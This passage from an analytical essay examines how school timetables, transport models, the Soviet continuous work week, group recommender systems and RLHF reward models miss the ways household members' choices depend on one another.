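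Unequal survey response is a weaker explanation. Schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates, so if that had skewed the plan, we would expect most of the anger to come from their families. But nearly everyone was white in a photograph of the protesters that the researchers showed Ito, although only about 15% of families in the school system are. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, did oppose the plan, arguing that parents of colour were more likely to have low-paid jobs with inflexible hours. This objection concerns couplings with work, but the survey would have missed many of these parents even with better questions.

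Some families stood to lose a good start time. Before the plan, 10% of white elementary pupils started before 8:00, compared with 31% of black and 27% of Latino pupils. A white family with one child and flexible jobs could have objected only because its child would have to get up earlier. Giving more weight to stability would have pleased such families, but it would also have preserved more of the inequality.

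To find out how much the links between siblings' school times mattered, we would need to compare families at the same school who faced the same change, some with another child at a different school and some without. If the families with a child at another school had objected much more, that would be good evidence that these links mattered. A count of petition signatures doesn't allow this comparison.

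### San Francisco's good-enough schedules

Two of the Boston researchers, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, later worked with Zhen Lian on the same problem in San Francisco. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (Delarue, Lian and Martin, 2026) presents a system that let policymakers explore many schedules themselves. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue works, the researchers used a simpler estimate of transport costs, so the program could produce a schedule in tens of seconds instead of Boston's 30 minutes. The researchers narrowed the options to a few thousand that were "good enough", and policymakers ticked boxes in a Google spreadsheet to set constraints and see which schedules best fitted them.

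The district chose its new times by April 2021 and introduced them that autumn at all 133 schools. The number of different start times fell from as many as 18 to three: 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* puts the transport savings at more than $5 million a year.

San Francisco differed from Boston in other ways that could explain the calmer reception. California had passed a law requiring later starts for older students, so the district had to act. It chose the new times while its schools were teaching online. Delarue called this a clean slate, since many families had already lost their usual routines. And no school had to open at 7:15. The spreadsheet may have helped, but we can't tell how much from this comparison.

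It is also unclear whether the San Francisco model accounted for how different schools' timetables fit together within a household. UVA Darden reports that the chosen schedule linked schools in one way, by giving many nearby elementary schools the same finishing time so that their teachers could train together. According to *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from INFORMS, an association of operations researchers, users could see how their choices affected community preferences and existing routines. Neither source mentions whether the model accounted for siblings at different schools.

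Someone who knew about such families could still have ruled out a schedule that didn't suit them, but only if that person used the tool. Drossman and colleagues, who have since tested AI agents on a simplified version of the problem, list parents and principals among the users, while INFORMS mentions only district leaders.

SFUSD also planned new school zones that would each offer families a range of start times, according to its *Student Assignment Policy Research Partnerships*. Parents could then look for a combination of schools and start times that worked for them without having to explain why, as long as the schools they wanted had room.

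In 2022 the district surveyed families and staff at its elementary and K-8 schools. Patel, in *Surprise?*, counts 6,304 responses, so the figure of about 27,000 people in published accounts is probably the number invited. Respondents' satisfaction with the new hours averaged 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.09 among parents whose school had their first choice of the three start times, 2.73 among those with their second choice, and 1.84 among those with their third.

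Response rates ranged from under 10% at some schools to almost 50% at others. Correcting for differences between schools changed the average by only 0.04, but this wouldn't remove the bias if contented parents at each school were more likely to answer. Patel also found that satisfaction fell by about 0.03 points for every minute a school's start moved later. That makes it more likely that Boston's parents objected specifically to starts as early as 7:15, rather than to earlier starts in general.

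The survey left out high schools, so we can't learn much from it about families like Ana and Ben's. Many parents were very dissatisfied even though they got their first choice. Some of them may have had another child whose school now opened at an awkward time. The district could find out by asking these parents about all their children's schools together.

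## What do transport and working-time plans miss when they treat people one at a time?

A transport agency rarely knows which of its passengers live together, whereas a school district can find out which children are siblings. When the agency retimes a bus, it can count the minutes each passenger gains or loses, but it can't tell whether one passenger's journey depends on another's. Governments and employers can miss similar connections when they plan working hours if they count each person's days off without asking who else is free on those days.

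### Predicting one person's trips

Planners traditionally forecast travel demand with a four-step model. They estimate how many trips start and end in each district, match the starts with the ends, divide the trips between cars, buses and other modes, and assign them to particular roads and lines. These steps don't connect a trip to the rest of the traveller's day. *Recovering Individual-Level Activity Sequences from Location-Based Service Data* (2025) explains that researchers developed activity-based models to overcome the limits of this approach. These models start with what people have to do and build a daily sequence for each person, such as home, work, shop, home.

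Even a model that covers a person's whole day can treat that person separately from everyone else. *Spatial patterns of transportation choice in Niterói* (2026) simulates a Brazilian city whose residents do six kinds of activity: home, work, school, restaurant, recreation and errands. None of the six is taking someone else somewhere. The model groups stay-at-home parents with retired and unemployed people as having no fixed commitments, which gives them the most freedom to fit in restaurants and errands. But a parent who collects one child at noon and another at three may have less freedom than an office worker.

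Modellers often use information about households. *TransMode-LLM* (2026), which applies language models to travel behaviour, lists the numbers of children, workers and vehicles among the household characteristics that earlier researchers linked to travel. According to an older review of the field, *Modeling Household Interactions*, most research until then had at best added such facts to models of individuals. This can make predictions more accurate on average, for example if mothers of two are more likely to drive. But the prediction for a particular mother stays the same if her husband's bus service changes, because she still has two children and one car.

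Fare cards record where and when their owners board and, on some systems, where they get off. Analysts can join these records into a rough picture of one person's day, but they can't see who was waiting at the stop. A small child who travels free may not have a card.

### Two buses and a handover

Suppose a father works days and a mother works evenings, and they hand over their three-year-old at the bus stop near their home. He finishes work at 16:55, and her shift starts at 18:30. Each bus runs every 20 minutes. The agency then retimes both routes to make them faster:

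| | Old timetable | New timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Father boards near work | 17:00 | 17:10 |
| Father reaches the home stop | 17:37 | 17:42 |
| Mother boards at the home stop | 17:45 | 17:40 |
| Mother reaches work | 18:25 | 18:15 |

Each journey gets five minutes shorter, so the parents' total travel time falls from 77 minutes to 67. But her bus now leaves two minutes before his arrives. She would be late if she took the next bus, and he can't leave work in time to catch an earlier one, so they have to pay a sitter. If that is as bad for them as 30 extra minutes of travel, the change leaves the household worse off by the equivalent of 20 minutes.

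Either change alone would have helped, because it would have left three minutes for the handover. The test from the first section gives −20 + 0 − 5 − 5 = −30. The agency would see only two shorter journeys. If the mother later switched from the bus to driving, her card would stop appearing in the records, and nothing would connect this to a change on her husband's route.

Maps of how well connected a neighbourhood is can mislead in the same way. *Spatial-Knowledge-Graph-Grounded LLM Agents for Neighborhood Livability Evaluation* (2026) points out that measures based on location show which opportunities are nearby, but generally not whether household members can coordinate their visits. A clinic 15 minutes away isn't much use to an elderly man if his daughter has to take him and it closes before she finishes work.

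### Scheduling a whole household

Wilfred Recker published a model in 1995 that plans the day for all members of a household together. *The Household Activity Pattern Problem* (Recker, 2000) gives a general version. Given a list of things the household has to do outside the home, the model searches for the best way to get them all done. Recker adapted mathematics developed for delivery vans, treating each activity as picking up a parcel and the return home as delivering it.

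In simplified notation, the model has to choose three sets of numbers:

- H(m, i, j) is 1 if household member m goes straight from activity i to activity j, and 0 otherwise.
- X(v, i, j) is 1 if car v makes that trip, and 0 otherwise.
- T(i) is the time at which activity i starts.

It picks the values that minimise the household's travel costs, subject to these constraints:

- Exactly one member does each activity, so for every i the values of H(m, i, j), added up over all members and all next stops, come to 1.
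- Nobody can be in two places at once. If H(m, i, j) = 1, then T(i) + s(i) + t(i, j) ≤ T(j), where s(i) is how long activity i takes and t(i, j) is the travel time.
- Each activity has opening hours, so a(i) ≤ T(i) ≤ b(i).
- People can make a trip only if a car with enough seats makes it too.

The first constraint means if the father goes to the pharmacy, the mother doesn't have to. The last means if she has taken the only car, he can't drive to football. The bus example needs one more constraint, that the father must reach the stop at least two minutes before the mother leaves it. The new timetable breaks this constraint, which the old one met, so a planner who had included the constraint would have found the problem before changing the buses.

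Like the laboratory's budget in the first section, these constraints limit what the household can do but aren't couplings. *Black box behavioural modelling* (2025) notes that Recker's original model minimises the burden of travel and ignores how much people value the activities themselves. It can find a schedule that gets everything done, but can't represent a couple who would each drive ten minutes further to have dinner together. A later model, OASIS, builds on Recker's and chooses activities, places and ways of travelling by their utility. Recker's original model also covered few choices of route, parking or means of travel, according to *Integrating Travel Demand and Network Modelling* (2019), though other researchers have since added public transport and a choice of destinations.

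Other modellers use travel surveys to estimate how household members influence each other. *A model for joint choice of daily activity pattern types* (Bradley and Vovsha, 2005) models every member's type of day jointly. Broadly, a person can go to work or school, go out only for other things, or stay at home. A household of four has 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations, and the model can give a combination a higher probability when several members have the same type of day.

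Suppose a survey finds that a parent stays at home on 10% of weekdays, a child stays at home on 10%, and both do so on 6%. A model that treats them separately predicts that both stay at home on only 1% of weekdays (10% of 10%). It gets the total number of trips right, so a planner who checked only the totals wouldn't notice the error. But if the school closes for a day, this model predicts that 90% of parents will go out. A model that links the two predicts 40%, assuming that the parents in the survey stayed at home because of the child and not because both had a holiday.

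Some models also generate shared outings directly. One for the Columbus, Ohio, region first predicts how many outings a household makes together, then what kind of group goes, and finally which members take part. *A Model for Work Activity Schedules with Synchronization for Multiple-Worker Households* (Gupta and Vovsha, 2010) coordinates the working hours of people who live together, because people value doing something together differently from doing it alone. *A Household Daily Non-Mandatory Activity Participation and Duration Modeling* (Vukovic, 2017) describes a method that predicts every member's solo and shared activities outside the home at once, instead of one decision after another.

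Household ties can make people respond less to a policy than a planner would expect. If a city charges people for driving at five o'clock, a father who swims alone may go at seven instead, but he will probably pay if he is driving his daughter to a lesson at five. A policy can also affect people it wasn't aimed at. *A Multiple Discrete-Continuous Model for Independent- and Joint- Discretionary-Activity Participation Decisions* concludes that measures that affect one adult directly could also change what their spouse does and what the two do together. So a planner can't correct a person-by-person forecast just by scaling it up or down.

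### The planners' reply

Planners have good reasons not to do this everywhere. A household model needs a travel diary from every member for the same day. If each person independently has an 80% chance of completing one, a household of four supplies a full set only 41% of the time. The agency then has to pay for a larger survey or accept a sample skewed toward households that are good at completing diaries.

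Planning for household members together also takes much more computation. Suppose two people have three errands each. If we plan their days separately, each has six possible orders, so there are 12 to check. If either person can do any of the six errands, there are 5,040 ways to divide and order them, even before choosing times or cars. General-purpose software can solve small examples, but a city has hundreds of thousands of households. *The Time of Day Household Activity Pattern Problem* describes the existing versions of Recker's model as a laboratory prototype that doesn't fit easily into a forecasting system. *Black box behavioural modelling* reports that one team got a simultaneous scheduling method to work inside a transport demand model, but only by limiting it to the timing of activities.

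Privacy is harder to deal with than cost. An agency could search its fare-card data for pairs of cards used at the same stop around the same time every weekday. The search would find the two parents, along with many strangers who catch the same buses. It might also reveal meetings that people want to keep private.

How much these links matter depends on the decision. An agency deciding how many buses to buy mostly needs totals, which a person-by-person model can get right. But if it is about to retime two buses so that they arrive in the opposite order, it needs to know about handovers. It could publish the draft timetable and ask passengers whether anyone else relies on their arriving by a certain time, which would be much cheaper than modelling every household in the city.

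### Free time that other people share

The parents at the bus stop need to be free at different times, but many people want to be free at the same time as others. Unemployed people are a good test of how much this matters, because if weekends are pleasant only because people don't have to work, someone without a job should feel no better on Saturday than on Tuesday.

*Time as a Network Good* (Young and Lim, 2014) used survey answers from more than half a million people and found that unemployed Americans feel better at weekends. Parker's (2014) summary of the research for Stanford University, *Happiness spikes on weekends, even for the unemployed*, reports that emotional well-being rises by about 15% at weekends and that the unemployed get about three-quarters of the boost that workers get. Workers' time with family rises from three and a half hours a day to almost seven, and the pattern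 for the unemployed is similar. Young and Lim call time a network good, meaning that, like a telephone, it becomes more valuable when more people have it at once.

Company may not explain all of the weekend boost. An unemployed person may also feel less pressure to look for work on a Sunday, or less embarrassed about not having a job to go to. People who spent their weekends alone got very little of the boost, which supports Young and Lim's explanation, but people who are often alone may differ from others in ways that also affect their mood. Still, the value of an extra free day clearly depends on when it falls.

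Couples' working hours give evidence about what people do to get time together. Hamermesh (2000), in *Togetherness*, studied more than 8,000 American couples from the 1970s, all with both partners working. If 80% of husbands and 60% of wives were at work at ten in the morning, random pairing would put both at work in 48% of couples. Hamermesh found that, at most hours of the day, both spouses were at work significantly more often than random pairing predicts. At night the difference was too small to be sure of.

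Couples who earned more had more free time in common than couples who worked the same number of hours but earned less. In the 1970s data, an extra dollar of the wife's earnings had a larger effect than an extra dollar of the husband's, which wouldn't happen in a household that pooled its income. By the 1990s this difference had disappeared. The effects were small. A 10% rise in the wife's earnings went with about 0.3% more shared free time, or roughly two and a half minutes a day for a couple with 13 shared hours off work, including the night. The data show only when both partners were off work, not whether they spent that time together.

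Much of the overlap probably takes no effort from couples. *Synchronous Leisure, Jointness and Household Labor Supply* compared couples with similar single people and found that only about 12% of couples' simultaneous leisure, or 45 minutes a day, came from coordinating their schedules. Most people work similar hours, so two partners who never discussed their schedules would still be free together on most evenings. Couples may value the other 88% just as much, but we can't measure how much they value it by looking at what they do to get it. *Timing, togetherness and time windfalls* (Hamermesh, 2002) found that working couples became less synchronised after the 1970s, though they still overlapped more than random pairs would.

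The French 35-hour week from the first section is better evidence. Firms moved from 39 hours to 35 at different times, so the law often changed only one partner's hours, and it did not change the couple's income. In a 2012 draft, Goux and colleagues estimated that for every hour less a wife worked, her husband worked 0.24 hours less. For fathers of young children, the figure was 0.58 hours. The husbands kept their usual hours but did less unpaid extra work and took more of their paid holiday or sick leave. An official who looked only at the women covered by the law would have missed about a fifth of the total drop in these couples' working time.

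Goux and colleagues suggest, as one explanation for the wives' weaker response, that men had more control over their schedules. A wife might have wanted the extra time with her husband just as much but been unable to leave work early, so her working hours wouldn't reflect this preference.

Children give couples reasons to take time off separately and reasons to take it together. In Hamermesh's data, parents had less free time in common than couples without children. If two parents each have ten hours a week for childcare, they can cover 20 hours by taking turns but only ten if they look after the child together. Yet Cosaert and colleagues found that Dutch parents would give up at least €2.08 an hour to do childcare together instead of alone. A rule that always gave couples the same hours off would therefore fail many parents, including the two at the bus stop.

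### The Soviet Union's staggered week

In 1929 the Soviet government took away the common day off. The economist Yuri Larin wanted factories to run every day of the year, and proposed dividing workers into five groups that would rest on different days. Under the Council of People's Commissars' *Continuous Work Week* (1929), people worked four days and rested on the fifth. Each workplace drew up its own timetable of rest days, and everyone got at least 72 a year.

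For each worker considered alone, this was generous, since workers had previously had 52 Sundays off. But if a husband and wife worked in different places that assigned their groups independently, they had a one-in-five chance of getting the same rest day. The other four-fifths of such couples would never have an ordinary rest day together, though they would still share five national holidays. On average, such couples would share about 14 ordinary rest days a year instead of 52. In a household of four whose days were all assigned separately, the chance that everyone would get the same day was 1 in 125.

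Complaints about staggered rest days started almost immediately. Wood (2016), in *Labor Days*, quotes a letter published in *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, in October 1929. The writer asked what there was to do at home with wives at the factory and children at school, and concluded, "It is no holiday if you have to have it alone." Frost (2018), in *For 11 Years, the Soviet Union Had No Weekends*, quotes another letter from someone whose mother, father and brother were all free on different days, and reports that people colour-coded friends in their address books by rest day.

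Few detailed accounts of family life under the new week survive, so we can't tell how many households felt this way. Some people also missed Sunday for religious reasons, and weakening the church was one of the government's aims. But the complaint in the letters is about resting alone, which would have been a problem on any day of the week.

The government soon made concessions. In November 1929 it gave 1.5 million workers another year before they had to switch. According to the United Press Association's *Conditions in Russia*, the official reason was a shortage of technical supervisors, which partly contradicted an unofficial story that the new week had broken down because families wanted the same day off. In March 1930, Frost writes, officials began to recognise families' requests for the same rest days.

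Matching spouses' days off couldn't solve the whole problem, because people also want to see friends and relatives in other households. A wife might want the same day off as her sister, who wants the same day as her own husband, who wants the same day as his brother. Granting all these wishes would give everyone in the chain the same day off. Time's *Staggerers Unstaggered* (1931) quotes a worker who was out when his friends visited on four days of the week, and who found them out when he visited on the fifth.

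The government's official reasons for abandoning the staggered week concerned factories, not families. In *New Conditions — New Tasks in Economic Construction* (June 1931), Stalin complained that nobody took responsibility for particular jobs any more, that workers handled machines carelessly and that many machine tools broke down. Time's report adds that machines needed a regular day of rest for maintenance, and that deputies filled in badly on their managers' days off. Wood lists workers never seeing their families among the system's problems, but Stalin's passage on the continuous week doesn't mention this.

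Yet Stalin's reason also involves a coupling, between people who share a machine. Five workers may each do a good day's work and still wear out a lathe if none of them knows what the last one did to it. Stalin thought better organisation could fix this, and pointed to the railways, which had kept the continuous week and made particular people responsible for particular jobs. Such a reorganisation would not have given families a shared day off. Yushmanova (2019) connects the two problems in *Continuous Work Week*, arguing that the loss of a common rest day weakened people's sense of responsibility and made Sundays more important to them, and that Soviet society clearly needed one day off for everyone.

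In December 1931 the Soviet Union moved to a six-day week, with everyone off on the 6th, 12th, 18th, 24th and 30th of each month. Workers got about 60 regular rest days a year, roughly 12 fewer than under the staggered system, but could now spend them with other people. The government chose this for them, so we don't know how many days off they would have given up to share the remaining ones.

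## How do recommender systems choose for people who watch, eat or travel together?

Recommender systems use a person's ratings or past choices to predict what that person will like. But Nielsen, a company that measures television audiences, reported in 2024 that 47% of viewing in American homes involves more than one person at a time. When several people want one film, restaurant or holiday, the system usually predicts how each of them would rate every option and then combines the predictions.

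### One account, several people

A shared streaming account poses a different problem, because the system has one viewing history for several people. Suppose a father watches crime dramas late at night and his daughter watches cartoons after school. The system may suggest cartoons to him at eleven at night. To serve either of them alone, it has to separate their tastes. If they watch something together, it has to combine their tastes, which takes more than knowing who watched what.

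*Guess Who Rated This Movie* (2014) merged the ratings from each of 272 two-person households into a single account, then tested ways of identifying which member had given each rating. Cable companies face the same problem with television. *Who's Watching TV?* (Clark, Paiement and Provost, 2016) used records from about 215,000 set-top boxes in 75,000 households, which showed the channel but not who was watching. The industry's usual method counted everyone in a household as a viewer of everything the household watched. An advertiser looking for men in their thirties might therefore be advised to buy time on Lifetime, which once called itself "television for women", because many of those men lived with women who watched it.

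Clark and colleagues instead started from the habits of people who live alone and adjusted them to fit each household's history. They estimated that women who lived with men watched more of the sports channels NBC Sports and Golf than women in all-female households, and that men who lived with women also watched more of both channels than men in all-male households. Compromise between partners doesn't explain both results, because it should have led the men to watch less. The results are only a hint that living together changes what people watch, because people who live with a partner may differ from other people in age or outlook, and the researchers had to infer who was watching.

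### Three rules and three winners

Suppose the system knows who is in the room and how each person would rate each option. It still needs an aggregation rule. Masthoff (2004), in *Group modeling*, illustrates the choice with three imaginary viewers who rate ten video clips from 1 to 10. Three of the clips are enough to make the rules disagree:

| | Clip A | Clip B | Clip G |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 10 | 4 | 6 |
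| Adam | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Mary | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 21 | 18 | 17 |
| Lowest rating | 1 | 4 | 5 |

- **Highest total** adds up the ratings and picks A, which Adam hates. Averaging the ratings gives the same result.
- **Least misery** looks only at each clip's lowest rating and picks the clip where that is highest, which is G.
- **Average without misery** drops every clip that anyone rates below some threshold, then picks the highest average among the rest. With a threshold of 4, it drops A and picks B.

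With a threshold of 5, average without misery would pick G instead. Whoever sets the threshold can therefore affect which clip is chosen, even without seeing the ratings.

Early systems used different rules. PolyLens, which recommended films to groups, used least misery because its designers assumed that a small group is as happy as its least happy member. MusicFX chose background music for a company gym with a version of average without misery, and added some randomness so that the same station didn't always win. Under least misery, one person can veto a film that everyone else loves. Choosing the film with the highest total rating avoids this, but can leave the same person in the minority every week. *A Flexible Recommendation System for Individuals and Groups* (2026) uses least misery for members who can't adapt and an average for those who can.

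### A film that works only in company

These rules take each person's rating as fixed, whoever else is in the room. Masthoff points out that it may not be, since a teenager might happily watch a programme with his younger siblings but not with his friends. Suppose a family is choosing between a documentary and an old musical. None of them would put the musical on alone, but they love singing along to it together:

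| | Mother, alone | Father, alone | Daughter, alone | Each of them, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Musical | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 |

If the system has only the ratings for watching alone, highest total picks the documentary by 21 to 12, and least misery picks it by 7 to 4. Average without misery also picks it, and a threshold of 5 would rule out the musical before any averages were compared. Everyone rates the documentary higher, so any sensible rule will choose it. Like Ana and Ben's parents, the family has given accurate ratings that leave out what they prefer as a group.

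The rules make this mistake when company improves some films much more than others. If watching together added 2 to everyone's rating of every film, the rules would still correctly choose the documentary. As with a small split cost, the coupling would be real but wouldn't change the best choice.

Viewing records give some evidence that people watch different things in groups than they do alone. *A Large-scale Exploration of Group Viewing Patterns* (Chaney, Gartrell and colleagues, 2014) studied 50,200 Americans whose households had Nielsen meters that recorded who was watching. In June 2012 the meters logged 279,546 group views and 813,615 individual ones. Feature films took up a larger share of viewing when adults and children watched together than when either watched alone or with people of their own age group. Groups of men spent nearly twice as much of their viewing time on sport as men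 watching alone.

Both patterns may have more ordinary explanations. Families may be together on Saturday evenings, when channels show films, and men who like sport may seek each other out. The study also counted a group view whenever two members of a household each watched at least half of the same broadcast on the same day, so a couple watching in separate rooms could count as a group.

Chaney and colleagues then tested how well people's individual viewing predicted what they watched together. They scored each rule for combining members' preferences by how often it ranked a programme the group watched above one it didn't, so guessing would score 50%. Using the highest of the members' predicted preferences scored 83.0%, averaging them scored 82.6%, and using the lowest (least misery) scored 79.7%. For couples of a man and a woman, a more flexible formula that let the effect of one partner's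 preference depend on the other's scored 83.1%, compared with 82.9% for the best simple rule.

Simple rules work well most of the time, and the flexible formula barely improves on them. The formula also showed that when both partners disliked a programme, they watched it together even less often than the simple rules predicted. This seems to count against the musical, but it is an average over everything a couple dislikes. The formula uses only the partners' individual preferences, so it would give the musical the same score as an equally unpopular lecture. To tell them apart, a system needs to know what the family has enjoyed together.

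### Learning from what groups chose

Many newer systems train on groups' own past choices. They store a short list of numbers for each person and each item, and multiply the two lists together to predict how much the person will like the item. For a group of three, a simplified version of the calculation is

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + g

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the members' individual scores for the item, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. The last term, g, is a correction for this group and this item, which the model calculates from a further list of numbers for the group. Training adjusts all these numbers until the items that a group chose score higher than items it didn't choose.

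Without g, the musical would score 4 and the documentary 7 however we set the weights, so the musical could never win. If the family keeps choosing musicals, training can raise g for musicals until they score higher.

Learning a separate set of preferences for each group works for what researchers call persistent groups, such as households, which stay together long enough to build up a history. A system can treat such a group almost like one more user. Four colleagues having dinner together for the first time have no history, so the model has no basis for estimating their preferences as a group. *Overcoming Data Sparsity in Group Recommendation* (2020) criticizes AGREE, a model that uses this approach, for being unable to make good recommendations to groups with no record.

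A recommender can use data from similar groups to choose for a new one. A system that has seen many parents watching with young children could guess that a new family will like musicals. Chaney and colleagues found that when interest was low, a small increase in a child's interest affected joint viewing more than the same increase in an adult's. But other families' choices won't reveal that this family loves a certain musical because the parents met in a school production of it.

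Even persistent groups often have little recorded data. The most common travel benchmark, from the Chinese tourism site Mafengwo, covers 995 groups and 3,595 group visits, or fewer than four visits per group on average. According to *AlignGroup* (2024), the benchmark includes only groups with at least two members who had visited three or more places. *From Individual to Group* (2025) uses 1,117 ratings from 143 real groups at an American university, about eight per group.

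The main household benchmark, CAMRa2011, may not record joint choices. It has 290 households and 145,068 household ratings of films, or about 500 per household. The data come from a 2011 competition in which one task was to guess which member of a household had rated a film. According to *Identifying Users From Their Rating Patterns* (2012), each of the 5,450 household ratings in that test came from a single member whose identity the organisers withheld. If the rest of the household ratings arose in the same way, a model could do well on CAMRa2011 by learning only what individual members like.

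### An illusion of progress

Much of the dramatic improvement in published results on these two benchmarks in recent years wasn't real. In *Are We Really Making Progress in Group Recommendation?*, Ma and Cheng (2026) retrained five recent models and six older ones. In most of the tests, a model had to find the one item in a list of 101 that the group had chosen, so a random guess would be right about 1% of the time.

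Several of the models produced scores in such a narrow range that many items tied for first place. The test lists always put the correct answer first, and the sorting software tended to keep it ahead of the items it tied with. A model that gave every item the same score could therefore look nearly perfect.

One 2026 model, DGGVAE, appeared to rank the right film first for households 93.2% of the time. When Ma and Cheng broke ties at random, the figure fell to 6.1%. When they also retrained the model without the squeezing, it reached 22.7%, close to the 22.5% of an older model, CubeRec. On the travel data, CubeRec was slightly ahead, by 64.1% to 63.3%. After the corrections, the recent models had no consistent advantage.

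This doesn't show whether any of the models learned preferences that are missing from the members' individual ratings, because the older models also learn about groups and none of the eleven is a plain average of the members' scores. It would help to add a plain average to the comparison and to count separately the cases where a group chose something that all its members had rated low.

### Groups whose members never met

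Because records of real groups are scarce, many researchers create artificial ones by grouping random users from a database of individual ratings, such as MovieLens. *C³* (2025) uses a benchmark of this kind alongside the household and travel data. *Explaining Group Recommendations via Counterfactuals* (2026) generated 50 random groups of five people and 50 of ten, and calculated each group's score for an item by averaging the members' predicted scores.

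That is reasonable for the paper's purpose, which is to study how to explain an average. But made-up groups are a problem when researchers use them to find out which method serves groups best, because these groups never chose anything. The researchers have to decide what the right answer would have been, and they usually calculate it from the members' ratings. *Coupled or Decoupled Evaluation for Group Recommendation Methods?* (Peska and Malecek, 2021) describes a common version in which researchers treat the individual scores predicted by a recommender system as the truth.

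Suppose the test defines a group's true rating as the average of its members' ratings. The musical's true rating is then 4 by definition, so a system loses points for recommending it and gets full marks for averaging the members' ratings. This definition assumes that groups have no preferences beyond those their members have individually, so the test can't provide evidence for that assumption.

*Observing User Behavior in Group Recommender* compared real groups' choices of travel destinations with the average, lowest and highest of their members' ratings, and found that no single rule described how all the groups behaved.

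### Who chooses the rule?

If groups differ in how they settle disagreements, a system has to pick a rule or ask for one. People can now ask a chatbot to choose for their group. *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (2025) tested whether language models can apply a rule stated in the prompt. An August 2026 audit examined what language models do when the prompt doesn't specify a rule.

Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three models 2,000 problems in which two people had each rated five options. Half the problems used random ratings from 0 to 10, and half used real ratings from pairs of MovieLens users. In 1,200 of them, highest total and least misery picked different winners. Each model saw every problem three times, with different instructions about who should decide how to combine the ratings, which made 18,000 responses in all. These are the results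 for the problems where the rules disagreed:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended one option when nobody said who should choose the rule | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Recommended one option when the user had reserved the choice | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| Recommended one option when the user had left the choice to the model | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When users reserved the choice, the models almost always explained the result of each approach and asked which one to use. The prompt told them to consult the user if reasonable approaches led to different options, so their asking is weaker evidence of judgement than if they had done it without being told. But the instruction didn't make them ask about everything, since they recommended the shared favourite 83% to 100% of the time when both people had one.

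When the prompt didn't specify a rule, the models' choices varied widely. With random ratings, GPT recommended the option with the highest total 95.5% of the time, compared with 59.2% for Qwen and 43.9% for Claude. With the MovieLens ratings, GPT's figure fell to 55.6%. In a separate check, repeating the same prompt changed the recommendation in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. The models could all do the arithmetic, since they picked the correct winner in all 1,500 trials where Du specified the rule.

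In one problem, the user rated option C 1 out of 10 and option D 4, while the other person rated them 9 and 4. C has the higher total, and D has the higher minimum. GPT recommended C, the user's lower-rated option, without asking. When the user left the choice to the models, GPT and Qwen picked C, and Claude picked D.

For an ordinary film night, most people probably want a quick answer, and a chatbot that asked about aggregation rules every time would soon annoy them. The chatbot could instead recommend C and add that D would be better if they want to avoid a film that one of them hates. For a shared holiday or a flat, asking first makes more sense. But the user in Du's prompts is only one of the two people, so asking the user lets one person choose a rule that affects both.

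### What people call a fair compromise

A system that has to choose a rule itself could use the one that people find fairest. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared adding up the benefits to different groups with multiplying them. In one of their scenarios, a health proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of two others. Another proposal saves each of the three groups $51. The first proposal has the higher sum (203 against 153), but the second has the higher product (132,651 against 10,201) because multiplying by the one group's $1 saving adds nothing to the first proposal's product.

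Participants chose the best compromise from three proposals. When the sum and the product disagreed, 116 of 216 answers matched the product and 37 matched the sum. Many people seem to have struggled with the bare numbers, because only 56 of 132 answers matched the two methods even when they agreed. Charts made the preference for the product clearer. With a bar chart whose area represented the sum, which ought to have favoured the sum, 165 of 216 answers matched the product and 26 matched the sum. Moore and colleagues also found that people preferred the product to least misery.

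Multiplying the ratings for Masthoff's three clips gives 100 for A and 180 for both B and G. This rules out A, which Adam hates, but leaves B and G tied. The participants were also American adults judging health policies for strangers, and they might accept a more lopsided outcome within a family.

Real households seem to favour the keenest viewer. In the Nielsen data, a rule that follows that person's preference predicted joint viewing better than least misery, which scores each option by its least satisfied viewer. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people may take turns, as the British couples did when choosing between household goods and outings. A system that evaluates each evening separately would not detect turn-taking.

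Masthoff's experiments fit this explanation. When 39 students chose clips for the three imaginary viewers, they cared about fairness and tried to avoid misery. But in a second experiment, people judging whole sequences of clips put more weight than Masthoff expected on showing each viewer a favourite, even if someone else hated it. In a third, the mood and topic of one clip affected how people rated others. Someone planning an evening's viewing therefore has to consider which clips go together, as well as who is watching.

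## How does training on human feedback lose couplings?

A recommender system that knows only how each family member rates the musical alone will never suggest it. Chatbots that plan film nights, holidays and school runs can make the same mistake, because part of their training also comes from people's ratings. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook last updated in September 2026, describes three steps:

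1. Developers train a language model to follow instructions.
2. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, which gives any output a score.
3. The language model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

RLHF made ChatGPT a success and is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. According to Lambert, RLHF mainly teaches style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. A family's dislike of sending its children to separate schools is also hard to write down, so RLHF looks like a natural way to teach it.

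### From comparisons to scores

The second step usually relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers y to another response y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Raters split 50–50 between responses with equal scores. They choose a response that is 1 point ahead 73% of the time, and one that is 2 points ahead 88% of the time. Training works backwards from the choices to the scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the quantity it minimises:

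loss = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))))

Here y⁺ is the response the rater chose and y⁻ is the one she rejected. A comparison adds a lot to the loss if the rejected response has the higher score, and almost nothing if the chosen one has a much higher score. If raters choose one of two responses 88% of the time, the loss is lowest when that response scores 2 points higher than the other.

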